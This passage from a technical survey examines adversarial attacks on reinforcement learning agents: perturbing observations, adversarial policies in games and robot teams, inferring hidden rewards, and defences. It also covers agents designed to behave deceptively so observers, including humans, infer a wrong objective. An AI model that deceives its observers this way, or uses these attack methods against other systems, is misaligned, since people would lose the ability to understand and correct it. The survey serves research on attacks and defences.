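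Here $H$ is entropy, and both terms are also conditioned on the current state and the victims' current actions. Li and colleagues noticed that the attacker can increase $I$ without influencing the victims, by adapting its own actions to what they are about to do. Its actions then predict theirs better, which shrinks the second term.

They therefore dropped the second term. The first term alone rewards unpredictable victims, much like the entropy attack of Fujimoto and colleagues, so they replaced it with a measure of how close each victim comes to a target action. For victim $i$ with target $a_i^\tau$, it is

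$$I_i = -\big\lVert \bar p_i - \mathbf{1}_{a_i^\tau} \big\rVert_1,$$

where $\bar p_i$ lists the predicted probabilities of the victim's actions, averaged over what the attacker might do, and $\mathbf{1}_{a_i^\tau}$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for the rest. If a victim is 30% likely to take its target action, $I_i$ is −1.4. If the attacker can raise this to 50%, $I_i$ rises to −1.0. In the two tasks where Li and colleagues compared them, the attack worked better with targets than with entropy.

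None of this involves a reward, and Li and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't have the victims' rewards. But what the attacker maximises is

$$r^{\mathrm{AMI}} = r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i I_i,$$

and $r^\alpha$ measures how badly the team is doing at its task:

| What the victims learned to do | What $r^\alpha$ rewards |
|---|---|
| Defeat an enemy group in StarCraft | losses on the team's side and few on the enemy's |
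| Move a simulated robot quickly in one direction | low speed in that direction |
| Gather in one place | large distances between all the robots |

The score $r^\alpha$ also trains the agent that chooses the targets, so AMI is an attack with a stand-in objective, like the attacks of Zheng and Peng and their colleagues.

AMI outperformed four other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one StarCraft battle, the attacker split its team so that some soldiers reached the enemy before the others, and the team then failed to concentrate its fire.

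Li and colleagues also tested AMI and other attacks on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place, running each attack ten times. Under the other attacks, the attacker drove away and the remaining robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the victims left the group and joined the attacker. Every attack removed one robot from the team, so that loss alone cannot explain the difference.

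An attacker that wanted specific behaviour from the victims, such as one robot following it out of the room, could drop $r^\alpha$ and set the targets itself. Its objective would then be $\sum_i I_i$, which doesn't depend on the victims' reward or task, and it would influence them only through ordinary actions. The experiments with AMI don't show how well this would work, because the failure score helped to choose the targets as well as to train the attacker.

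## How much knowing the reward adds

Most of the attacks so far differ from one another in several ways, so comparing their results doesn't show how much knowing the reward helped the attacker. Measuring that requires an experiment that varies only what the attacker knows. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this by varying which signals an attacker could overhear.

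### Eavesdropping on the victim

In the paper's example, a vehicle sends camera images to a remote server, where the agent chooses actions and sends them back. Images, actions and rewards may travel on separate channels, some of them encrypted. The attacker can always read and alter the images, but it cannot interact with the environment. Depending on the case, it can also see the actions, the rewards, both or neither.

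The attacker trains its own network, the proxy, to predict something from the images. It then changes each image $x$ in the direction that most increases the proxy's loss $J$:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer. The attacker uses the proxy's own output for it, sometimes plus a small constant. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with $\epsilon = 0.03$ no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range. The attack works if the victim relies on the same image features as the proxy, even when the two networks produce different kinds of output.

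An attacker that sees only images trains its proxy to predict the next frame. In the game Breakout, for example, the proxy has to learn how the victim will move the paddle in order to predict where the paddle will be. If the attacker also observes rewards, the proxy estimates the victim's future reward. If the attacker observes actions instead of rewards, the proxy is a surrogate policy that imitates the victim.

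Inkawhich and colleagues tested the proxies on four Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest), with victims trained by deep Q-learning (DQN) or PPO. Small random noise hurt ordinary victims, so the researchers first trained their victims to tolerate it. They averaged each victim's score over ten episodes at each of five perturbation sizes. Their benchmark was a replica, an agent that the attacker trains using the victim's environment and rewards.

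| What the attacker overhears | What the proxy predicts | Damage compared with the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Images and actions | the victim's action | about the same in all four games |
| Images and rewards | the victim's future reward | usually needed larger changes to match it |
| Images only | the next frame | usually less, but about the same in Breakout |

These rankings cover both DQN and PPO victims. Breakout is probably an exception because nothing in it moves independently of the victim's play, so the next frame reveals the victim's action. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves independently, as do the fish in Seaquest. The reward-based proxy's task was harder because rewards in these games are rare and vary a lot. In Seaquest, it also focused less on the victim's submarine than on the objects around it.

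Observed rewards were therefore a poor substitute for observed actions when copying the victim, but the experiment provides little evidence about how useful rewards are for planning harm. None of the three proxies is used to find the action that would harm the victim most, and even the attacker that observes rewards uses them only to learn which parts of the image matter.

### Choosing when to interfere

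An attacker that observes all three signals can also choose when to attack. At each step, it predicts the next frame for every action the victim could take and estimates the future reward from each frame. It then applies the softmax function to these estimates and subtracts the smallest result from the largest. A large difference means the victim's choice of action matters, so the attacker alters the image only when the difference exceeds a threshold.

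Suppose the estimates for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the difference between the largest and smallest is 0.58. If the estimates are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the difference is only 0.03. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker would interfere in the first situation but not in the second. In Pong, the first situation might arise as the ball approaches the paddle.

This attack did markedly better than one that used the same imitating proxy at random moments, but worse than one that used the replica to time its interference. Since only the timing differed, the comparison with random moments comes closer to measuring what the reward adds. But an attacker without the reward could instead interfere whenever the imitating proxy is most confident. Inkawhich and colleagues rejected this idea because the proxy is trained on only one policy and so can't be used to judge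 how much each action matters. Their argument is reasonable, but a direct test would have shown how much of the improvement required the reward.

The experiments are also limited to single agents, attackers that alter the victim's input, and small networks from 2019. Atari games usually display the score on the screen, so even the attacker that does not intercept the rewards may have some information about them.

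### Wrong actions and lost reward

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, found that attacks based on imitation lowered the victim's score hardly more than random noise of the same size did in CartPole, Pong and Space Invaders. They recorded 500 episodes of each victim and trained a copy to predict its next action or its next ten. The predictions were about 90% accurate on average across the three games. In CartPole, changes calculated on the copy did alter the victim's actions more often than noise did.

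This partly reflects the choice of victims. Zhao and colleagues don't describe training them against noise, so noise alone could have done much of the damage. But changing the victim's action also doesn't lower its reward if the new action works just as well, and an attacker can't tell from a copy of the victim which mistakes would lower its reward.

The copies were more useful for changing the action the victim took several steps later, which the attacker could often do by altering a single frame. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a truck to crash only after they have had time to get out of the way. In their games, these delayed changes often did little harm to the score. An attacker can change the victim's action at a chosen time without knowing the reward, but to lower the score it needs to know which changes matter.

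### Planning with the reward

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks planned to lower the victim's reward with attacks that only disturb its choices. All of them alter the same victims' observations, within the same size limit. Three of the attacks do not use the reward. MinBest makes the victim's preferred action less likely, a variant adds momentum to MinBest's search, and MaxDiff moves the victim's action probabilities as far as possible from normal.

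SA-RL and PA-AD both train on the negative of the victim's reward. SA-RL has to learn the change to every pixel. In PA-AD, one part learns which action to push the victim towards, and another uses the victim's weights to calculate the change to the image. The table gives the victims' average scores in six of the 13 Atari tests. A2C is another training algorithm.

| Game and victim | No attack | MinBest with momentum (no reward) | SA-RL (reward) | PA-AD (reward) |
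|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 46,278 | 15,823 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| Alien, A2C | 1,615 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |

SA-RL did less damage than MinBest in all 13 tests, but this doesn't show that the reward is useless. PA-AD had the same reward signal and the same number of training steps as SA-RL, and its average damage was the highest in every test. SA-RL failed because its search was too hard, even though its objective was right.

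PA-AD's advantage over MinBest ranges from almost nothing in Seaquest to about 16,000 points in RoadRunner. Knowing the reward may not explain the whole advantage, because PA-AD also learns over many episodes and plans ahead, while MinBest treats each step separately. A fairer comparison would use a version of PA-AD trained on a score that doesn't use the reward, such as how often the victim's action changes.

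SA-RL does better on simulated robots, which observe between 11 and 111 numbers instead of an image. It did more damage than MaxDiff on all four robots. The Ant robot, for example, scored 5,687 without an attack, 1,759 under MaxDiff and −872 under SA-RL. Unlike MaxDiff, SA-RL doesn't need the victim's weights, so the attacker who knew the reward did more harm with less access to the victim's policy. However, SA-RL requires the attacker to train, which MaxDiff does not.

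Knowing the victim's reward can also help an attacker that only acts in the shared environment. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares attackers trained to maximise their own return minus the victim's with attackers trained only on their own return. In StarCraft II, the attacker trained on both returns won 98% of its games, while the other won 31%. The attacker's own reward in that game includes points for intermediate progress, which it can collect without hurting the victim much.

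In the humanoid games, which are closer to zero-sum, the difference was smaller. The victim won or drew 26% of the runner games against the new attacker and 48% against the old one. In humanoid sumo, the figures were 53% and 65%. In sumo between four-legged robots, the new attacker learned to jump out of the ring, because the match counts as a draw if a player falls without touching its opponent.

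Guo and colleagues also changed the training algorithm so that each update should increase the difference between the two returns. A simpler version that used the same rewards but lacked this property did not produce strong attackers. The 98% figure therefore depends on both the additional information and the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't show whether a simple score for winning would have closed the gap.

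### Which attacks can be compared

The table lists the main attacks in the order of what they change, starting with attackers that only choose their own actions.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | What it sees | What it changes | Victim's reward used? | Victim keeps learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | make the victim lose | the game and its result | its own actions | the result only | no |
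| *Imitating Opponent to Win* | maximise its own payoff | the game, the victim's actions, its own payoff | its own actions | no | no |
| Guo and colleagues | own return minus the victim's | the game and both rewards | its own actions | yes | no |
| Peng and colleagues | make the task fail | its surroundings and the outcome | its own actions | stand-in | no |
| AMI | make the team fail | the state and everyone's actions | its own actions | stand-in | no |
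| Fujimoto and colleagues, from recordings | make the victim uncertain | states and the victim's actions | its own actions | no | no |
| Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar | maximise its own payoff | the victim's action probabilities | its own actions | partly inferred | yes |
| IMAP | make the task fail | states and success or failure | its own actions or observations | stand-in | no |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, imitating proxy | cause wrong actions | images and actions | observations | no | no |
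| PA-AD | lower the victim's reward | states, rewards and weights | observations | yes | no |
| AdapAM | lower the team's reward | states, actions and rewards | one agent's observation at a time | yes | no |
| Misalign | disrupt coordination | the team's observations | observations | no | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | violate safety limits | policies and critics | some agents' observations | yes | no |
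| RAT | produce chosen behaviour | states and weights | observations | no | no |
| AdvBandit | cause low-value choices | descriptions of the options, and choices | descriptions of the options | inferred | yes |
| *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* | produce a chosen policy | how the agents act while training | rewards | alters it | yes |

An attack can use the reward without trying to lower it. One version of the attack by Zhu and colleagues pushes victims towards actions that their reward critic rates highly, because such actions can lie close to safety limits.

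Two rows are comparable only if the attackers had the same aim and powers and faced the same victims. The imitating proxy and PA-AD both alter Atari images, but only the proxy's victims had trained against noise. PA-AD also limited the change to each pixel to between 0.0002 and 0.005, far below the 0.03 in the example above. AMI and AdapAM both attack teams in StarCraft, but AMI takes over a team member and AdapAM does not. RAT counts how often the victim does what the attacker wants, which cannot be converted into lost reward.

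Attacking a victim that keeps learning is a different problem from attacking a frozen one, so AdvBandit's results don't carry over to the rows with frozen victims. Even where one group ran both attacks, the comparison may be about something other than the reward. For example, the comparison between IMAP and the method of Gleave and colleagues was about exploration. *Imitating Opponent to Win* trains a copy of the victim alongside the attacker, gives the attacker access to it, and reports better results than earlier methods, including Guo's. That comparison is more about knowing the victim's policy than knowing its reward.

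The claim that attacks work as well without knowledge of the reward as with it therefore has some support, but only for certain aims. An attacker that sees the victim's actions can cause mistakes about as well as one that has a replica of the victim. When the aim is to cause the most damaging mistakes, knowing the reward sometimes helps a great deal.

### A poor signal for the right objective

The most striking result in favour of reward-free attacks is Fujimoto and colleagues' Breakthrough experiment, where an entropy attacker beat one trained on wins and losses. It has the same problem as the comparison between MinBest and SA-RL. The attacker trained on wins and losses had few wins to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that winning was the wrong objective.

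Suppose an untrained attacker wins one game in 1,000 by luck. It has a 37% chance of winning none of its first 1,000 games, in which case it would have learned nothing from the results.

Better training can strengthen an attacker without changing its objective. Chen et al. (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Training for Two-Player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, recorded how earlier states had turned out and added these evaluations to the attacker's reward. They report that this produced stronger attacks than existing methods in simulated robot games. A reward-free attack should therefore have to beat a well-trained attacker that knows the reward before anyone concludes that knowing it adds nothing.

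### Knowing whether the attack worked

As with Misalign, researchers can use the reward to choose between versions of an attack trained without it. A harm-seeking attacker without the reward could run the same versions but would not know which to keep.

Neither MaxDiff nor MinBest uses the reward, but an attacker needs some measure of success to know which works better in a given game. Sun and colleagues report that MaxDiff reduced an A2C victim's score in Seaquest from 1,752 to 46, while MinBest with momentum reduced it to 179. In Breakout, MaxDiff reduced the score only from 356 to 304, while MinBest with momentum reduced it to 74.

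Knowing the reward helps an attacker more when there are more trained attacks to choose from. Suppose an attacker has trained ten attacks without the reward, and the damage from each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. On average, choosing one at random does 50 damage, while using the reward to choose the best does 91.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks which changed more actions did not lower the score much more, so counting changed actions is a weak substitute for knowing the reward. A crash or a lost game is a better substitute when the attacker can observe it. Guo and colleagues suggest training the attack in a version of the game with visible rewards, then using it where the rewards are hidden. This requires the attacker to find such a version and assume that its rewards match the victim's.

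### An experiment that would isolate the reward

A controlled experiment would give every attacker the same frozen victim, recordings, attack algorithm, amount of computing and powers, and vary only the score each one trains on. One attacker would train on the negative of the victim's true reward. The others would train on the victim's entropy, how often its actions change, a reward inferred from its behaviour, or random numbers. The random score would show how much damage comes from the algorithm and the data alone.

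The scores also need to arrive equally often, since otherwise the experiment would partly measure how easy each one is to learn from. The researchers could add up each score over an episode and give the agent the total at the end, which leaves the objective unchanged if there is no discounting. They could then run a second version that spreads the totals over the individual steps, using the same method for all of them.

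To separate training from evaluation, each attacker would produce several candidate attacks and submit one, with or without seeing how much reward each candidate cost the victim:

| | Chooses a candidate without the reward | Chooses a candidate with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trains without the reward | A | B |
| Trains with the reward | C | D |

The difference in damage between A and B measures how much knowing the reward helps in choosing an attack, and the difference between A and C measures how much it helps in training. If B did nearly as much damage as D, an attacker that could measure its success would hardly need to know the reward during training.

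The choice of victims also matters, because in a game where every mistake loses, any attack that causes mistakes will look as good as an informed one. AdvBandit's test with the true reward had this weakness. A better test would take one frozen policy and score it under several reward functions that could each have produced it, as with the delivery robot's goals X and Y. An attacker working only from behaviour would have to attack the same way each time, while an informed attacker could adapt to each reward. The difference in damage would measure how much the attacker gains from knowing the true reward.

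The experiment would need many training runs. The Breakthrough results of Fujimoto and colleagues had spreads of 10 to 20 percentage points. If win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the experiment would need about 35 runs of each attacker to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level. With ten runs each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Playing more games with the same trained attackers would not solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

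## Whether hiding the reward protects the victim

To make attacks harder, an owner can hide the agent's reward, policy or learning rule. How much hiding each one helps depends on what the attacker wants.

| What the owner hides | Effect on a harm-seeking attacker | Effect on a self-interested or target-behaviour attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | cannot measure harm, unless it can see the victim fail | can still measure its own success, but must learn how an adapting victim will respond |
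| The policy | must learn the victim's responses from recordings or play | the same |
| The learning rule | finds it harder to predict how an attack will change the victim | finds it harder to infer payoffs from the victim's updates |

Hiding the reward is therefore most effective against an attacker that wants to cause harm, but even this attacker can often use a substitute for the reward. Peng and colleagues, for example, scored visible failures such as collisions.

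Hiding the policy usually means hiding the network's weights, because an agent in a shared environment cannot hide its behaviour. Without the weights, an attacker can still train a copy of the victim or play against it, and some attacks need only the victim's observations. Keeping the learning rule secret makes no difference if the victim has stopped learning. If the victim is still learning, an attacker that knows the rule may be able to infer payoff differences from a few updates, but no single method works against every no-regret learner.

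Keeping the reward function in a locked file is easy. The difficulty is that the agent's behaviour may reveal it anyway.

### How choices reveal a utility function

Economists use revealed preference theory to test whether a record of choices could come from someone maximising a utility function, a score of how good each outcome is. If it could, the method constructs a utility function that fits the choices. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes that the agent is solving a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities the observer knows.

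Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, apply the test to a radar that adapts its signal to the target it is tracking. The target, which is the attacker, varies its manoeuvres and records how the radar responds. Each manoeuvre $\alpha$ is like a list of prices and the radar's response $\beta$ like a basket of goods, since the radar divides limited energy between several kinds of measurement. The radar maximises its utility $u(\beta)$ subject to $\alpha \cdot \beta \le 1$. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), an adversary that knows this utility could predict the radar's sensing strategy and degrade it by jamming.

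Suppose an agent has 12 units to spend on two goods, and its utility is $\sqrt{b_1} + \sqrt{b_2}$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the amounts it buys. Its best choice is (8, 2) at prices of 1 and 2, and (2, 8) at prices of 2 and 1. The two choices are consistent because each basket would have cost 18 at the other prices, which is more than the agent had to spend.

An agent that bought (2, 5) at the first prices and (5, 2) at the second would fail the test. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 9 and had 3 left to spend on more of either good. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

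Afriat's theorem, from the 1960s, extends this reasoning to any number of choices. A record is consistent with utility maximisation exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ for each choice $t$ such that

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, \alpha_t \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_t) \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of choice $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is how much an extra unit of budget would have been worth at the time. If such numbers exist, the observer can turn them into a utility function that explains the whole record:

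$$u(\beta) = \min_t \{u_t + \lambda_t\, \alpha_t \cdot (\beta - \beta_t)\}.$$

Many sets of numbers usually satisfy the inequalities, so the observer ends up with a set of possible utility functions.

### Slightly worse choices on purpose

In inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to behave so that an observer will infer the wrong objective. Pattanayak and colleagues (2021) have the radar choose responses for which its true utility satisfies Afriat's inequalities by only a small margin. The true utility then lies near the edge of the observer's set of possible utilities, and an observer that picks an estimate from the middle will be wrong. Among the responses that achieve this, the radar picks those closest to its best ones.

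The agent with 12 units to spend could do the same. The table gives the margin for its true utility, using the values of $\lambda_t$ from its best choices.

| Choices at the two sets of prices | Utility of each choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) and (2, 8) | 4.24 | 1.06 |
| (6, 3) and (3, 6) | 4.18 | 0.53 |
| (4, 4) both times | 4.00 | 0 |

Halving the margin reduces the agent's utility by 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for removing it. Partial concealment loses little utility because utility changes slowly near the best choice, so moving half as far from that choice causes only about a quarter of the loss.

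*Meta-Cognition* (2022) reports a 20-manoeuvre simulation of a radar whose attacker sees its responses with some noise. The attacker uses a statistical test that wrongly rejects a true utility maximiser at most 5% of the time. The radar weighs its own performance against the probability that its true utility fails the test.

| Weight on confusing the attacker | How often the true utility fails the test | Radar's loss of utility |
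|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 |

In this simulation, the radar could achieve a utility of roughly 1.2 per response. Even if the losses are per response, a loss of 0.043 is only about 4% of that. The last row has more confusion and a smaller loss than the row above it, so the search evidently did not always find the best trade-off.

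The percentages probably overstate the protection. They measure how often the true utility fails the test, but an attacker that considers every possible utility may find another one that passes. It would then correctly conclude that the radar is maximising something, and its estimate of the utility might be close enough to be useful.

In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) hide a radar's budget rather than its reward. The budget is the limit on the resources the radar can use for transmission, and the attacker wants to learn it. The attacker already knows the radar's utility, which is the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise, and influences it by adding interference. The radar responds as if its limits were slightly different, changed just enough to reduce the margin by a chosen share $\eta$.

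In a simulation with 100 rounds, concealment required the radar to violate its budget more as $\eta$ increased from 0.05 to 0.95. A radar with a fixed power supply may be unable to do this. The margin also depends only on the pair of responses that fits worst, so an attacker that ignored a few odd responses might still estimate the budget well.

Both papers leave attackers that know about the masking to future work. This is a serious gap, because an observer that knew the shopper always moved halfway towards equal amounts could work back from (6, 3) to (8, 2). The radar must also know the attacker's whole sequence of manoeuvres in advance, because the method chooses all the radar's responses together.

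### How much of a hidden reward observers recover

Research on reward privacy in reinforcement learning has often used differential privacy, which adds noise so that a small change in an algorithm's input barely changes the probability of any output. If $d$ and $d'$ are two similar inputs, an algorithm $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs $S$. The smaller $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the stronger the protection. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by about 11%, and an $\epsilon$ of 10 lets them differ by a factor of 22,000.

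*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* treats two reward functions as similar if they are at most 1 apart. The guarantee is much weaker for goals that are further apart. The delivery robot's goals X and Y differ by 9, so with $\epsilon = 1$ some behaviour could still be about 8,100 times as likely under one goal as under the other.

The paper tests eight such methods on 24 small grid worlds, with $\epsilon$ ranging from 0.1 to infinity (no protection). The observer knew the environment and the agent's complete policy, and used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward. The distance between the reconstructed and true rewards did not depend on $\epsilon$, so more noise did not make the reward harder to recover.

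The observer still may not have recovered the whole reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even without noise, so the distances could be similar because all the reconstructions were equally poor. In the published examples, one reconstruction clearly showed an obstacle and another identified blocks of rewarding squares in a maze, but a third marked a dead end as rewarding. The training algorithm mattered more than the noise. Agents trained with deep Q-networks revealed less than agents trained with value iteration, an exact planning method, although both performed about equally well.

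Randomising the agent's actions can make matters worse. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* analyses a method that makes the policy as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a minimum. The resulting policy is the one that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot \text{reward} + \text{entropy}$$

for some positive $\lambda$. This is the maximum-entropy model that many observers already assume, and lowering the minimum reward only raises the temperature. An observer with an accurate picture of the agent's behaviour can therefore recover a reward that ranks every policy correctly, however much performance the agent gives up. In experiments, ten recorded runs were enough for the observer to find a policy almost as good as the best one under the true reward.

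This can backfire for the delivery robot. If it always takes corridor 1, it reveals nothing about whether its goal is X or Y. At a temperature of 10, it would use corridor 2 on 48% of its trips under goal X and 27% under goal Y, so an observer could tell the two goals apart after about 100 trips. Under goal Y, the robot would also lose 2.7 of its 10 units of reward per trip.

The correct ranking applies only to the environment where the observer watched the victim. An attacker that changes where actions lead can still misjudge the harm, as with the robot diverted from the loading dock.

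The same paper proposes misleading the observer instead. Its Max Misinformation algorithm gives the agent an "anti-reward" for going where the best policy would not go. The agent maximises this anti-reward while keeping its true expected reward above a minimum that the owner sets. The table compares two versions of the algorithm with an earlier method that adds noise to a deep Q-network. The table shows the correlation between the true reward and the one an observer recovered from the agent's exact behaviour, so lower numbers mean better concealment.

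| Environment | Added noise | Anti-reward based on whole runs | Anti-reward based on how often the agent visits each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The better version hid the reward only slightly better than noise did, and the other version hid it less well. Max Misinformation's main advantage is that the owner can choose the minimum performance in advance, whereas the noisy agents' performance varied widely.

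The paper also tested observers that knew about the deception. They clustered the places the agent visited and fitted a reward to only one cluster, which worked less well than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. An observer that knew the algorithm could instead search for a true reward that would have produced the observed behaviour, including the anti-reward. Kerckhoffs's standard requires the concealment to work against that observer too.

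Deceptive agents can also mislead human observers. Liu and colleagues found that people identified the true reward less reliably when they watched a deceptive agent than an honest one.

Newer work on privacy in reinforcement learning may not address this kind of observer. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) considers systems that learn from many users, each contributing one episode scored by their own reward function. It aims to limit what the learning process reveals about any one user's data. An agent could meet that standard and still reveal its owner's overall objective through its behaviour.

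### Testing, learning and switching

Fujimoto and colleagues propose three defences that do not depend on secrecy, although they did not test them. Developers can test an agent against reward-free attackers before using it for anything important, let it keep learning, or train several policies and switch between them.

Testing is the easiest to justify, but a developer knows the reward and should also test against attackers that use it. An agent that withstands an attacker without the reward may still lose to one that knows it. Fixing the weaknesses can also make an agent worse at ordinary play. The team that Peng and colleagues retrained in 2025 resisted attacks much better but won far fewer ordinary games. If a share $f$ of games is attacked, the original team wins $95(1-f)$% of its games and the retrained team wins $35(1-f) + 80f$%. Retraining therefore raises the overall win rate only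 if $f$ is above 43%.

The PATROL defence reduced performance in ordinary games much less, but attackers overcame much of it by retraining in different numbers. Testing therefore has to continue after each repair, as it did with KataGo.

An agent that keeps learning is harder to study because old observations become outdated, but an attacker can keep learning too. In Telikani and Gandomi's 2026 experiments, the AdvBandit attack retrained on recent rounds and often misled a learning victim, even one designed to resist attacks.

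A victim that keeps learning can also reveal its payoffs through its updates, and an attacker can train it. In the earlier game with actions A and B, a victim frozen at L would get 0 because the attacker would always play B. A learning victim gets 0.75, but it does so because the attacker has taught it to keep playing L. Against a victim frozen at R, the attacker would gain nothing from either action. Learning protects an agent with a bad fixed policy more than one with a good one. It also means the deployed agent is no longer the one its developer validated.

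Switching policies helps if different policies have different weaknesses. Suppose one attack beats policy 1 in 90% of games and policy 2 in 10%, and another attack does the reverse. If the victim picks one of the two policies at random before each game, either attack wins only 50% of the time. But an attacker that can recognise the policy from the victim's first few moves can choose the right attack and win 90% of games. The attacker can also train against the mixture, which is a fixed target.

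A larger set of policies makes the attacker's work longer but not necessarily harder. In the 2026 RevengeBench tests, language models reconstructed much of a hidden policy in five rounds of play, and they could repeat this for each policy in the set. The owner has to train all the policies and accept their average performance. If policy 1 wins 95% of ordinary games and policy 2 wins 85%, switching evenly between them wins 90%, which is 5 percentage points less than always using policy 1.

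Switching between policies can also reveal the reward. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* points out that a maximum-entropy policy is equivalent to a mixture of policies that uses the better ones more often. An observer who learns how often the agent uses each policy can therefore tell how the reward ranks them. Using all policies equally often would hide the ranking, but the agent would then use its worst policy as often as its best.

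### What partners lose

Anything that hides an agent's goal from attackers can also hide it from partners. For example, corridor 1 and the charging point might both be about to close when a helpful robot can keep only one of them open for the delivery robot. The helper's choice is the reverse of the attacker's, so if goals X and Y are equally likely, not knowing the goal lowers the reward the helper can expect to save by 2 units, the same amount by which it lowers the damage an attacker can expect to do.

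This matters most for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar agents. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, discuss agents that work together without prior coordination, such as controllers from different power plants. Some methods for such teams infer what kind of partner an agent is from its actions, so an agent that acts deceptively will mislead them.

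They also note that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with low skill. Hiding the reward makes the two harder to tell apart, because an agent that deliberately takes worse actions can look incompetent or hostile. If its partners then stop relying on it, the agent loses more than the reward it gave up to hide its goal. Their paper proposes research directions and contains no experiments, so the size of this loss is unknown.

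*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a preliminary draft by Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), uses a communication game that illustrates how much hiding information could hurt cooperation. Two players each privately receive one of 12 items and say one of 12 words. They then request a trade, which succeeds only if both correctly name the two items. If each player uses a different word for each item and the other knows the code, every trade can succeed. If both choose their words at random, each has to guess the other's item, and only one trade in 144 succeeds. The players are hiding their items rather than their rewards, but a partner that needs to know an agent's goal faces the same problem.

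Being easy to understand also makes agents vulnerable. Agents in this game can learn to cooperate by tracking public beliefs, which are estimates of each player's private information based on what everyone has seen. Fujimoto and Pedersen altered these beliefs during training. Agents almost always reached the best policy within 1,000 episodes without interference, but did so much less often when their beliefs were altered. The attack was demanding because it required full access to the policy and changed values between 0 and 1 by at least 0.3.

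An agent could avoid some of the drawbacks of hiding its goal by telling its partners the goal over a private channel. This protects the goal only if every partner is trustworthy, and Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly warn that an adversary might secretly control one of them.
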